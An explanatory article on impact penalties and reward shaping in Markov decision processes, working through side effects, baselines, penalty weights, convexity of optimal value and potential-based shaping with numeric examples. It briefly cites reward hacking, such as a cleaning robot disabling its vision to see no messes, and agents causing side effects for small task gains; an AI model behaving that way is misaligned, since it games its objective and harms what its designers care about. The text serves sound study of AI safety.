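# Impact penalties and auxiliary reward terms in Markov decision processes, and how they change optimal policies

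## Reward functions, side effects and the idea of an impact penalty

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by maximising a numerical reward. An impact penalty is a negative term in the agent's reward function, meant to discourage damage that the designer never thought to forbid. The penalty grows with the change the agent makes to its environment relative to some reference state. Impact penalties are a type of auxiliary reward, which is any term a designer adds to the reward for the job itself. Auxiliary rewards can also be positive, such as a reward for keeping future options open. All such terms work by changing which behaviour is optimal, so they are easiest to understand from the standard mathematical account of optimal behaviour.

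### Markov decision processes

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step t, the agent sees the state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, receives the reward rₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ) and moves to the next state. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future, as the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains.

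A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. What the agent earns from time t onward is the discounted return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sum of discounted rewards stays finite even if the agent acts forever, and an agent with a goal does better by reaching it sooner. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84 to one that needs 17.

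The optimal value of a state is the largest expected return that any policy can achieve from it:

V∗(s) = max over π of E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, π]

The optimal Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and behaves optimally afterwards:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V∗(s′)]

The expectation here runs over the possible next states s′. Since the best the agent can do in s is to take the action with the highest Q-value, the optimal value satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which ties the value of a state to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

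V∗(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ E[V∗(s′)] }

There is one such equation for each state. In a finite MDP with γ below 1, these equations have exactly one solution, and repeated substitution finds it. Each round computes the right-hand side from the current values, starting with any guess, and uses the results as the new values. This multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action that attains the maximum. Actions can tie, so an MDP may have many optimal policies, but they all share the same values.

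Many tasks end, and the model represents this with a terminal state, which transitions only to itself and gives zero reward, so V∗(s) = 0 there. Whatever happens in the real world after that point does not affect which policy is optimal.

### Side effects

Only the reward function in these equations expresses what the designer wants. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises choosing rewards that "truly indicate what we want accomplished". In practice, a designer specifies a reward for the assigned job, called the task reward, and leaves out most of the rest of the world.

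*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. In the first, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase on the shortest path will break if the agent walks into it. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but only the broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change to the environment that the task did not require, because the agent could have reached B by walking a little further.

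Murphy's figures show that a small difference in value can be enough to make the agent break the vase. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 on reaching B, and the path through the vase takes 15 steps while the path around it takes 17. The discounted reward is 0.86 for the first path and 0.84 for the second, so the maximum in the Bellman equation selects the first. The state records that the vase is broken, but no reward depends on this. If B is a terminal state, breaking the vase cannot reduce the agent's later rewards either.

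Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at the task. They distinguish this problem, in which the robot breaks the vase but does its job properly, from reward hacking, in which the agent games the task reward itself, as when a cleaning robot disables its own vision so that it sees no messes.

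Subtracting reward for a broken vase works when there is only one vase, but Amodei and colleagues point out that there may be many kinds of "vase". A robot moving a box across a room could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, extend this point to more powerful systems. A designer who gives an AI a goal can add "and don't kill anyone", but as the AI's influence grows, the designer must also rule out imprisonment, loss of happiness, loss of liberty and so on. Krakovna and colleagues accept that explicit penalties, or trial and error with the reward function, can be enough for an agent that works in a narrow set of environments, but they object that these methods need a lot of human input and are unlikely to scale to more varied environments.

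The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969, is a similar difficulty from older AI research. It is hard to describe the effects of actions efficiently, because a description has to cover what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, applies this point to rewards by splitting the reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part is relatively easy to get right, since the designer built the agent for that task. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen, including everything that should stay the same, so mistakes tend to occur there.

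A general remedy is plausible for two reasons. First, people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to be bad than good. Second, as Amodei and colleagues stress, side effects are similar across very different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a solution for one might transfer to the other.

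The precise definition of a harmful side effect is less settled. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) suggest in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* that a side effect is negative if it reduces the value still obtainable under the true reward function, which the agent does not know. They also observe that researchers do not agree on what formal problem the existing methods solve.

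### Optimal behaviour, not accidents in training

A learning agent can also break things because it has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they do, and some of these are dangerous. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot may usefully experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Research on safe exploration deals with this problem and includes much of the earlier machine-learning work on side effects.

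Impact penalties address side effects that come from the reward function rather than from imperfect learning. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two by imagining an oracle that returns an optimal policy for any reward function. Side effects that would still occur with the oracle's help come from the reward function, and better learning will not remove them. For example, a perfectly trained agent breaks the vase every time because breaking it is optimal under its reward function.

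This framing treats a reward function as the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues adopt it but caution that it can mislead, since in some kinds of training a reward is better understood as reinforcing whatever computation led to it. Results about optimal policies therefore describe the behaviour that maximises expected reward, and a trained system may behave differently.

### The general form of the penalty

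If side effects are changes to the environment, one answer is to charge for change. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues give, the agent receives at every time step

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁)

The first term is the task reward. In the second, b is the baseline, the state against which the present one is compared. It might be the state in which the agent started, or the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing. The deviation measure d quantifies how far the present state is from the baseline. The penalty weight β determines how much a unit of deviation counts relative to a unit of task reward. Baseline, deviation measure and weight are the three design choices behind an impact penalty, and a designer can largely vary each independently. The formula includes the penalty at each step, but a designer could instead apply it once, when the episode ends.

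The penalty can lead the agent to avoid breaking the vase but still break the eggs, without mentioning either. Going around the vase lowers the agent's value by only about 0.017, so a small penalty for breaking it makes the detour optimal. The agent can't make the omelette without breaking eggs, so the optimal policy still breaks them as long as the omelette's reward exceeds the penalty. A hard constraint would work less well here because, as Krakovna and colleagues note, a rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, however high its reward.

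This separation depends on the size of the penalty relative to the other rewards, though. If the only way around the vase were very long, or the reward for arriving at B very large, the same penalty would not stop the agent from walking through the vase. A plain measure of deviation also doesn't account for whether anyone minds the change. Amodei and colleagues call avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and note that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. Lindner and colleagues similarly describe a penalty for large changes as a coarse approximation of the missing part of the reward that concerns the environment.

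### Early proposals

Amodei and colleagues trace informal discussion of the idea to a 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong, "The mathematics of reduced impact". Armstrong and Levinstein worked it out at length in a 2015 text. They give the AI the utility function U = u − βR, where u represents its active goal, such as filtering spam, R measures its impact, and β is the weight on the penalty (μ in their notation). They want u to have an upper bound that is not too hard to approach and R to have no upper bound, so that the AI cannot justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain.

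"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" uses as its baseline the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To make that world well defined, the paper supposes that the start signal passes through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI has low impact if the probable course of the world given X is not too different from its probable course given ¬X.

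Taken literally, no AI could pass. Every action, and every failure to act, shifts particles around, and the differences compound over time. What ought to count is important change: it matters little if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been. So Armstrong and Levinstein put great weight on the choice of features that describe the world. They propose to describe it by a very long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to treat two worlds as the same if they agree on the whole list. Writing V for the list of values, one version of the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any such list:

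R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |

These variables serve as tripwires, so they don't need to matter in themselves. Armstrong and Levinstein think it would take millions if not billions of them to ensure that an AI could not gain great power without changing some. A few variables are unusable because they depend too directly on whether the AI is running, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. A whole county's consumption would work if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

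Chaotic processes are a problem for this scheme. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter then picks Alice over Bob, partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. Making that breakfast should not count as high impact, and under their scheme it need not, because the AI could not have predicted the result and the two probabilities stay close. Lindner and colleagues reply that this protection weakens as agents get better at prediction. An agent that can foresee how its movements will alter the weather will find a difference even in coarse features, and the penalty will then push it towards doing nothing.

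Low-impact AIs are hard to make useful because people build them to change something. Armstrong and Levinstein's main answer is to exempt selected effects. A designer can leave the AI's output message out of the comparison, which blocks other routes of influence but doesn't make the message itself safe. In a more elaborate scheme, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One computes the x-coordinate and the other the y-coordinate, and each AI's objective covers only worlds in which the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI's contribution counts as harmless, but together they deflect the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can detect each other at work.

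In 2016, Amodei and colleagues presented machine-learning researchers with five practical research problems, one of which was avoiding negative side effects. One approach they suggested was an "impact regularizer", which penalises change to the environment. They recognised that the simplest version, a penalty for distance from the initial state, would lead an agent to resist all change, including natural processes and the actions of other people. They preferred comparing the outcome with that of a passive policy, but stopping suddenly does not really count as passive for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. They were also concerned that the penalty would depend heavily on how the state was described, since the choice of features and distance could determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

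Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing an agent's influence as well as the changes it makes. A cleaning robot would then have a reason to leave its water outside a room of delicate electronics, whether or not it planned to use any there. One existing measure of influence is empowerment, roughly the amount of information that an agent's possible actions can transmit to its future state. Other researchers had used empowerment as a positive reward. Amodei and colleagues considered making it a penalty instead, but judged that this would not quite work without changes. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. Worse, an agent penalized for being able to break a vase can reduce the penalty by destroying the vase now.

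## What an added term does to the Bellman equation and the optimal policy

An impact penalty enters the Bellman equation only through the immediate reward. For any fixed weight β, the agent maximises a new reward function, the task reward minus β times the penalty. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same equivalence for costs in general, where the best policy for a fixed weight on the cost is the one that maximises value under the modified reward. Standard methods for solving MDPs therefore still work, provided that the penalty depends only on information recorded in the state. For some baselines, the designer has to add information to the state to meet this condition.

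### The penalised equation

Let b′ be the baseline for the next state s′, and let c(s, a) be the charge, before weighting, that the agent can expect from taking action a in state s:

c(s, a) = E[d(s′; b′)]

The Bellman equation with the penalty inside is then

V∗(s; β) = maxₐ { r(s, a) − β c(s, a) + γ E[V∗(s′; β)] }

At β = 0 this is the original equation. For β > 0, the penalty for the present action is subtracted directly, and the agent's later penalties are already subtracted within V∗(s′; β). An action that incurs no penalty itself can therefore still lose value if it leads to a state from which the agent can't finish its task without one. The value of a terminal state remains 0, so the penalties stop when the episode ends, even if the vase stays broken.

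If the baseline is the starting state s₀, then b′ is always s₀, and c(s, a) is the average of d(s′; s₀) over the possible next states. Under stepwise inaction, b′ is the state that a no-op in s would have produced, so it depends only on s. Designers often add inaction rollouts to this baseline to catch delayed effects. The rollouts simulate a run of no-ops from s′ and another from b′ and compare the two. Both runs begin from the current transition, so the result is still a function of s and a. In all these cases the penalised problem is an MDP with the same states, actions and transition probabilities as before.

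The two baselines differ in how often the agent is penalized for the same damage. With the starting state as baseline, a broken vase makes every later state differ from s₀, so the agent is penalized again at each step. With stepwise inaction it is penalized once, because the next comparison begins from a state in which the vase is already broken. A penalty of d at every step of an endless episode adds up to a discounted total of d/(1 − γ), which is 10d at γ = 0.9 and 100d at γ = 0.99. A β that gives a mild penalty with stepwise inaction can therefore give a prohibitive one with the starting-state baseline.

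Randomness complicates the stepwise comparison, though it doesn't enlarge the state. Suppose the wind breaks a vase with probability ½ during a step, whatever the agent does, and d is 1 if the vase is broken in exactly one of the two states. If the designer draws s′ and b′ independently, they differ half the time, so even a no-op receives an average penalty of ½. To make that penalty zero, the designer has to use the same wind outcome in both draws or compare expected outcomes rather than sampled ones.

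A penalty doesn't always change the optimal policy. Potential-based shaping rewards leave every optimal policy unchanged, at any weight. A constant penalty c at every step of an endless episode also leaves them unchanged, since it lowers the value of every policy by the same βc/(1 − γ). If the agent can end the episode, however, the same penalty favours policies that finish sooner, because they incur it fewer times.

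### When the state has to grow

Lindner and colleagues write the baseline as a function of either the previous state, or both the starting state and the current time. The inaction baseline is of the second kind. At time t, it is the state the world would be in after t no-ops from s₀, and the agent's current state generally doesn't determine it.

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a vase rides on a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the vase would reach the end on step 5, and the agent lifts it off on step 1 and then stands still, the baseline contains a whole vase on the belt on step 3 and a broken one on step 6. The agent's own surroundings are the same on both steps, but the deviation from the baseline may differ. No function c(s, a) can express a deviation that changes while the state and action stay the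 same, so the Bellman equation above doesn't apply.

If the world is deterministic, the time t fixes the baseline state bₜ, and adding a clock to the state is enough:

V∗(s, t; β) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + E[−β d(s′; bₜ₊₁) + γ V∗(s′, t + 1; β)] }

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a time-dependent MDP of this kind as a stack of ordinary MDPs, one for each time step, in which every action leads to a state in the next layer. The best action in the same physical situation may differ from layer to layer. An agent that doesn't observe the time step can't represent such a policy, and it will see changes in the penalty as noise in the reward.

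In a random world the state after t no-ops is itself random, as Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency*. A clock may still be enough. If chance works separately in the real and the counterfactual world, and the agent never observes the counterfactual one, the designer can average d over the possible values of bₜ₊₁ and use that average as the charge for layer t. But if the same storm would have broken the same vase in both worlds, what has happened in the real world carries information about the counterfactual one, and the average discards it. The general solution is to carry the counterfactual state b along as part of the state:

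V∗(s, b; β) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + E[−β d(s′; b′) + γ V∗(s′, b′; β)] }

Here s′ follows from s and the agent's action, while b′ follows from b and a no-op, so the agent affects only the first state in the pair. When the two worlds share their chance events, the expectation is over the joint distribution of s′ and b′. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) define an auxiliary reward on a similar pair, whose second state is the one a baseline policy would have reached from the start of the episode in the same number of steps.

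Enlarging the state makes the problem harder to solve. A world with 1,000 states has up to a million pairs of actual and counterfactual states, whereas a 50-step clock gives only 50,000 combinations of state and time. In an endless episode, the clock takes infinitely many values, but there are still at most a million pairs. The agent also needs a way to determine b. Krakovna and colleagues gave it a perfect model of the environment for this purpose in their experiments with the inaction and stepwise baselines.

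If nothing in the world changes by itself, the state after any number of no-ops is s₀, so the inaction baseline is the starting state. Otherwise, the enlarged problem is still a finite MDP, with more states, so everything below also applies to it.

### Two routes and a vase

This example shows how the agent's behaviour depends on β. An agent with γ = 0.9 receives a reward of 1 on reaching its goal, where the episode ends. It can take a short route of four moves or a long one of six. Both routes open a door on move 1, which incurs a penalty of 0.1. The short route also breaks a vase on move 2, which incurs a penalty of 0.2. Each penalty applies once, as under stepwise inaction. The agent can also stay where it is, with no reward and no penalty.

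There is no discount on the first move, so the discount factor applies three times to a reward on the fourth move and five times to a reward on the sixth. The values of the three policies from the start are

- short route: 0.9³ − β(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.729 − 0.28β
- long route: 0.9⁵ − 0.1β = 0.590 − 0.1β
- staying put: 0

The short route is best until 0.18β reaches 0.139, at β ≈ 0.77. Above this weight, the agent takes the long route round the vase, which remains worthwhile until 0.1β reaches 0.590, at β ≈ 5.90. Beyond that, the agent doesn't open the door.

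| Penalty weight | Optimal behaviour | Discounted task reward | Discounted charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.77 | Short route, breaks the vase | 0.729 | 0.28 |
| 0.77 to 5.90 | Long route | 0.590 | 0.10 |
| Above 5.90 | Stays put | 0 | 0 |

The Bellman equation gives the same answer one decision at a time. When β = 1 and the agent is just past the door, going through the vase incurs a penalty of 0.2 now and brings the reward two moves later, for a total of −0.2 + 0.81 = 0.61. Going round brings the reward four moves later, worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. The agent therefore goes round, and the value of standing just past the door is about 0.656. At the start, opening the door is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.656 ≈ 0.490, which is more than 0, so the agent opens it.

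The agent decides whether to give up only at the first of these two points. Once the door is open, the long route incurs no further penalty, so an agent that starts with the door open will continue to the goal even at β = 100. The weight at which behaviour changes therefore depends on the agent's starting state.

The optimal value from the start state is 0.729 at β = 0 and falls linearly with slope −0.28 until β ≈ 0.77, where it is about 0.514. It then falls with slope −0.1 until it reaches zero at β ≈ 5.90, and it stays at zero for larger β. At each β, the optimal value is the highest of the three lines.

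These critical weights depend on the units of reward. If reaching the goal gave a reward of 50, as it does in some of the gridworlds of Krakovna and colleagues, both would be fifty times larger. They also depend on how long the penalties last. If the baseline were the starting state, the agent could neither close the door nor mend the vase, and the episode continued forever after arrival, every penalty would recur at each step and count ten times as much. The agent would then leave the short route at β ≈ 0.077 and stop pursuing the goal at β ≈ 0.59. A designer who carried over β = 1 from the stepwise version would get an agent that does nothing.

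### The optimal value as a function of β

Most of what happens in the example holds in any finite MDP. Fix a starting state, and for each policy π let J(π) be its expected discounted task reward and C(π) its expected discounted total of charges before weighting. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the value of the policy is

V(π; β) = J(π) − β C(π)

For a fixed policy, then, value is a linear function of β, with slope −C(π). This works because β affects what the agent earns along the way and has no influence on where a given policy takes it. The matrix form makes the separation visible. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and r and c are the vectors of its task rewards and charges in each state, the vector of values is

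V = (I − γP)⁻¹ (r − βc)

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands the inverse (I − γP)⁻¹ as I + γP + γ²P² + …, so its entries are discounted counts of the agent's visits to each state. These counts don't depend on the reward, and each row sums to 1/(1 − γ).

The optimal value is the highest of these lines at each β:

V∗(β) = max over π of { J(π) − β C(π) }

A finite MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, which takes the same action every time it visits a given state. With m actions and n states, there are at most mⁿ such policies. As a function of β, V∗ is therefore the maximum of finitely many straight lines, so it is piecewise linear. If the penalties are never negative, no line slopes upwards, and V∗ can't rise as β grows.

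It is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points of the curve never passes below the curve. To prove this, take two weights β₁ and β₂ and a weight β between them, β = θβ₁ + (1 − θ)β₂ with θ between 0 and 1. Let π be optimal at β. Since its value is linear,

V∗(β) = θ V(π; β₁) + (1 − θ) V(π; β₂) ≤ θ V∗(β₁) + (1 − θ) V∗(β₂)

The inequality holds because π can't do better at β₁ or β₂ than the policies that are optimal there. An agent that adapts its behaviour to a heavier penalty loses less value than one that doesn't.

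Research on agents with several objectives reached the same result in a more general form. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the optimal value as the upper surface of a set of linear functions, one per policy. In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) prove that the optimal value for a weighted sum of any number of rewards is convex and piecewise linear in the weights. An impact penalty is the case of two rewards, the task reward with weight 1 and the negated penalty with weight β. To prove convexity, they apply the Bellman equation repeatedly and show that the convexity inequality holds after every round, and so also in the limit, which is the optimal value.

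Convexity gives a quick way to find the whole curve. Solving the MDP at one weight yields a policy whose line is a lower bound on V∗ at every other weight. In the example, solving at β = 0 gives the line 0.729 − 0.28β, and solving at β = 10 gives the flat line at 0. These lines cross at β ≈ 2.60, where both are at zero. Solving at that weight gives the long route, which has a value of 0.330 there. Its line crosses the other two at 0.77 and 5.90. Solving at those weights finds nothing better, so the curve is complete after five solutions.

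When an auxiliary term adds reward, such as for keeping options open, the slopes have the opposite sign, so the optimal value never falls as the weight grows. The optimal value is still convex and piecewise linear in the weight.

### Heavier weights never raise the total charge

Let π₁ be optimal at weight β₁ and π₂ at a larger weight β₂. Neither policy can beat the other at the other's own weight:

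J(π₁) − β₁C(π₁) ≥ J(π₂) − β₁C(π₂)

J(π₂) − β₂C(π₂) ≥ J(π₁) − β₂C(π₁)

Adding these inequalities cancels the task rewards and leaves (β₂ − β₁)(C(π₁) − C(π₂)) ≥ 0. Hence C(π₂) ≤ C(π₁), so the total charge is no higher at the larger weight than at the smaller one. The first inequality then gives J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ β₁(C(π₁) − C(π₂)) ≥ 0, so the task reward is also no higher at the larger weight. The argument holds for auxiliary terms of either sign.

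If the charges differ, the two inequalities also imply that the task reward the agent gives up per unit of charge avoided lies between β₁ and β₂. As the weight rises, the agent always starts with the reductions in charge that lose the least task reward per unit. In the example, the agent first gives up 0.139 of task reward to avoid 0.18 of charge, a ratio of 0.77, and later gives up 0.590 to avoid the remaining 0.1, a ratio of 5.90.

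Wherever the optimal-value curve is straight, its slope is minus the total charge of the optimal policy. *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* (2008) relies on the equivalent fact in a problem where an agent earns a subsidy for each time slot in which it leaves a communication channel alone. The derivative of the optimal value with respect to the subsidy is the discounted time for which the agent leaves the channel alone, which rises in steps as the subsidy grows. The agent can't observe the channel's condition directly and works with a probability instead, so the problem has infinitely many states. For channels where one good slot makes another more likely, there are also infinitely many steps. Convexity and monotonicity still hold in that setting, and only the finite number of pieces is specific to finite MDPs.

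Where the curve bends, two policies tie, and the optimal value doesn't determine which one the agent will follow. At β ≈ 0.77, for example, breaking the vase and going around it are both optimal. Park and colleagues give an example with one state and two objectives, in which one action gives a reward of 3 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and another action does the reverse. With equal weights, both actions are optimal, though each earns nothing on one objective.

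The result concerns the total charge, so a heavier weight can still cause a particular kind of damage that a lighter one avoided. Suppose one route takes four moves and passes through three doors, with a charge of 0.1 on each of the first three moves. Another takes five moves and breaks a vase on move 2, with a charge of 0.2. The discounted charges are 0.271 and 0.18. The agent takes the doors when β is below about 0.80 and breaks the vase when β is above that. For a designer who cares far more about vases than these charges imply, raising β past that point makes the outcome worse.

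Discounting can be misleading in a similar way, because the agent can lower its total discounted penalty by postponing damage, even when the same things end up broken. Breaking a vase on move 20 adds only 0.2 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.027 to the total, about a seventh of what it adds on move 2.

### Behaviour that no weight selects

Each policy π can be plotted as a point, with its total charge C(π) on the horizontal axis and its task reward J(π) on the vertical. In the example, the points are (0, 0) for staying put, (0.1, 0.590) for the long route and (0.28, 0.729) for the short one. Maximising J − βC means sliding a line of slope β upwards until it touches the last of the achievable points. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies the related case where the agent minimises long-run average costs, and finds that the achievable points fill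 a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The sliding line always stops at a corner or along an edge.

A policy below the upper edge of this shape isn't optimal at any weight. This happens to the detour around the vase if it is long enough. If there were no detour, the agent would take the short route and break the vase for β below 0.729/0.28 ≈ 2.60, and stay put above that. A detour of n moves has the value 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1β, and it is optimal for some β only if this value is positive at β ≈ 2.60. A 13-move detour narrowly meets this condition, but a 14-move detour has a task reward of 0.254 and would need about 0.260. With the 14-move detour, the agent switches directly from staying put to breaking the vase as β falls.

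Naiff and Goel discuss setting the weight cautiously, by starting so high that the agent does nothing and then lowering the weight until the agent completes its task. They warn that this assumes a smooth transition, with a range of weights in between at which the agent is both safe and effective. In the original example that range runs from 0.77 to 5.90. With the 14-move detour no such range exists, and at the first weight low enough for the agent to do anything useful, it breaks the vase.

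### How much task reward the penalty can cost

Suppose that the expected charge for a step is never negative and never more than d_max. Let π₀ be optimal for the task reward alone and π optimal at weight β. Because π is at least as good as π₀ once the penalty counts,

J(π₀) − J(π) ≤ β (C(π₀) − C(π)) ≤ β C(π₀) ≤ β d_max/(1 − γ)

The last step holds because the penalty at each step, before scaling by β, is at most d_max, so the discounted sum of penalties is at most d_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = d_max/(1 − γ). The agent therefore gives up at most β·d_max/(1 − γ) in task reward.

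General results on changed rewards give similar bounds. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) derives that the optimal values under two reward functions differ by at most the largest difference between the rewards, divided by 1 − γ. This limits how far the curve V∗(β) can fall below V∗(0), but that fall isn't the same as the task reward lost, because V∗(β) has the penalties subtracted from it. By a lemma in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024), a policy that is optimal for one reward function falls short of the optimum under another by at most twice the largest difference, divided by 1 − γ. For an impact penalty, this bounds the lost task reward by 2β·d_max/(1 − γ). The bound above has no factor of two because the penalty can only lower the reward, whereas the lemma allows for changes in both directions.

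The bound always holds, but it is loose. In the two-route example d_max is 0.2, so at β = 1 the bound allows a loss of 2, which is more than the value of the whole task. The intermediate expressions are much closer to the true loss of 0.139. The penalty that the unpenalised agent would have incurred gives a limit of 0.28, and the penalty actually avoided gives 0.18. The bound gets looser as the agent's horizon grows. At γ = 0.99, the last step of the derivation multiplies d_max by 100, as if the agent could do the worst possible damage at every time step forever.

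A companion bound limits the damage that remains. If doing nothing earns no reward and incurs no charge, the optimal value is at least 0, so β C(π) can't exceed J(π), which in turn can't exceed J(π₀). Therefore

C(π) ≤ J(π₀)/β

At β = 5 in the example, this caps the discounted charge at 0.146, and the agent actually incurs 0.1. The cap depends on inaction incurring no charge. If the baseline is the starting state and the world changes by itself, the agent may incur a charge even when it does nothing, and some of the charge may remain at every weight.

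## Potential-based shaping: an added reward that leaves optimal policies unchanged

Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, without meaning to change what it eventually does. This practice, called reward shaping, can produce unintended behavior. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

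Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short row of states with no discounting. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. The agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, so it can collect more reward by repeating these steps forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the two steps total −2, as they did before the bonus, and the agent no longer gains by repeating them.

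Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this repair in general form. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is a function that assigns a number to each state, and adds the following reward to every transition:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that the MDP with reward r + F has the same optimal policies as the MDP with reward r. This holds for any weight β on F, because β times a potential is another potential. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the result to work by Porteus in 1975.

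### Why the optimal policies stay the same

Along a path of T steps, the added rewards have the discounted sum

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹F(sₜ₌ᵀ₋₁, sₜ₌ᵀ) = γᵀΦ(sₜ₌ᵀ) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms carry the same power of γ, so they cancel and the sum telescopes. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded Φ, the last state's discounted potential shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't change −Φ(s₀), so the values of all policies shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

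The Bellman equation gives a second proof. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q∗, and adding and subtracting γE[Φ(s′)] on the right, gives

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = r(s, a) + E[F(s, s′)] + γ E[max over a′ of {Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)}]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, and Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) solves it. The solution is unique, so this is the optimal Q-value under shaping. Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, so shaping doesn't change which actions are best. Klassen adds that the values of any policy shift by the same amount, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. With penalty weight β, the optimal value from s₀ is V∗(s₀) − βΦ(s₀), which is a straight line in β with no bends where the agent would switch policies.

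Shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged but can still have a large effect on learning, and that effect can depend on the agent's initial Q-value estimates. If the designer sets Φ = V∗, the shaped optimal values are zero everywhere, which should make the problem easy. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents that started with all estimates at −1 or all at 1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. An agent that started at 0 converged quickly, although its performance took longer to settle than that of an agent that started at 0.01.

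### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that only a potential-based reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies if the designer makes no assumptions about the transition probabilities or the task reward.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a test for whether an added reward is potential-based. It calls an added reward conservative if any two infinite paths from the same state collect the same discounted total of it, and proves that the conservative rewards are exactly those built from bounded potentials. The test helps explain why any other added reward can change the optimal policy. If two paths from one state collected different totals, then under some task reward the path with the smaller total would be slightly better, and the added reward would reverse the order.

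The 1999 proof allows for any transition, including jumps between distant parts of the world. Jenner and colleagues prove that added rewards that aren't potential-based can still change which policies are optimal when the designer knows that some transitions are impossible, as in a gridworld where the agent can't teleport. Their proof assumes that wherever two next states are possible, the agent might be able to choose between them by taking different actions.

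In a single MDP with a known task reward, many more added rewards are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all of them. A new reward r₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

r₂(s, a) + γ E[Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

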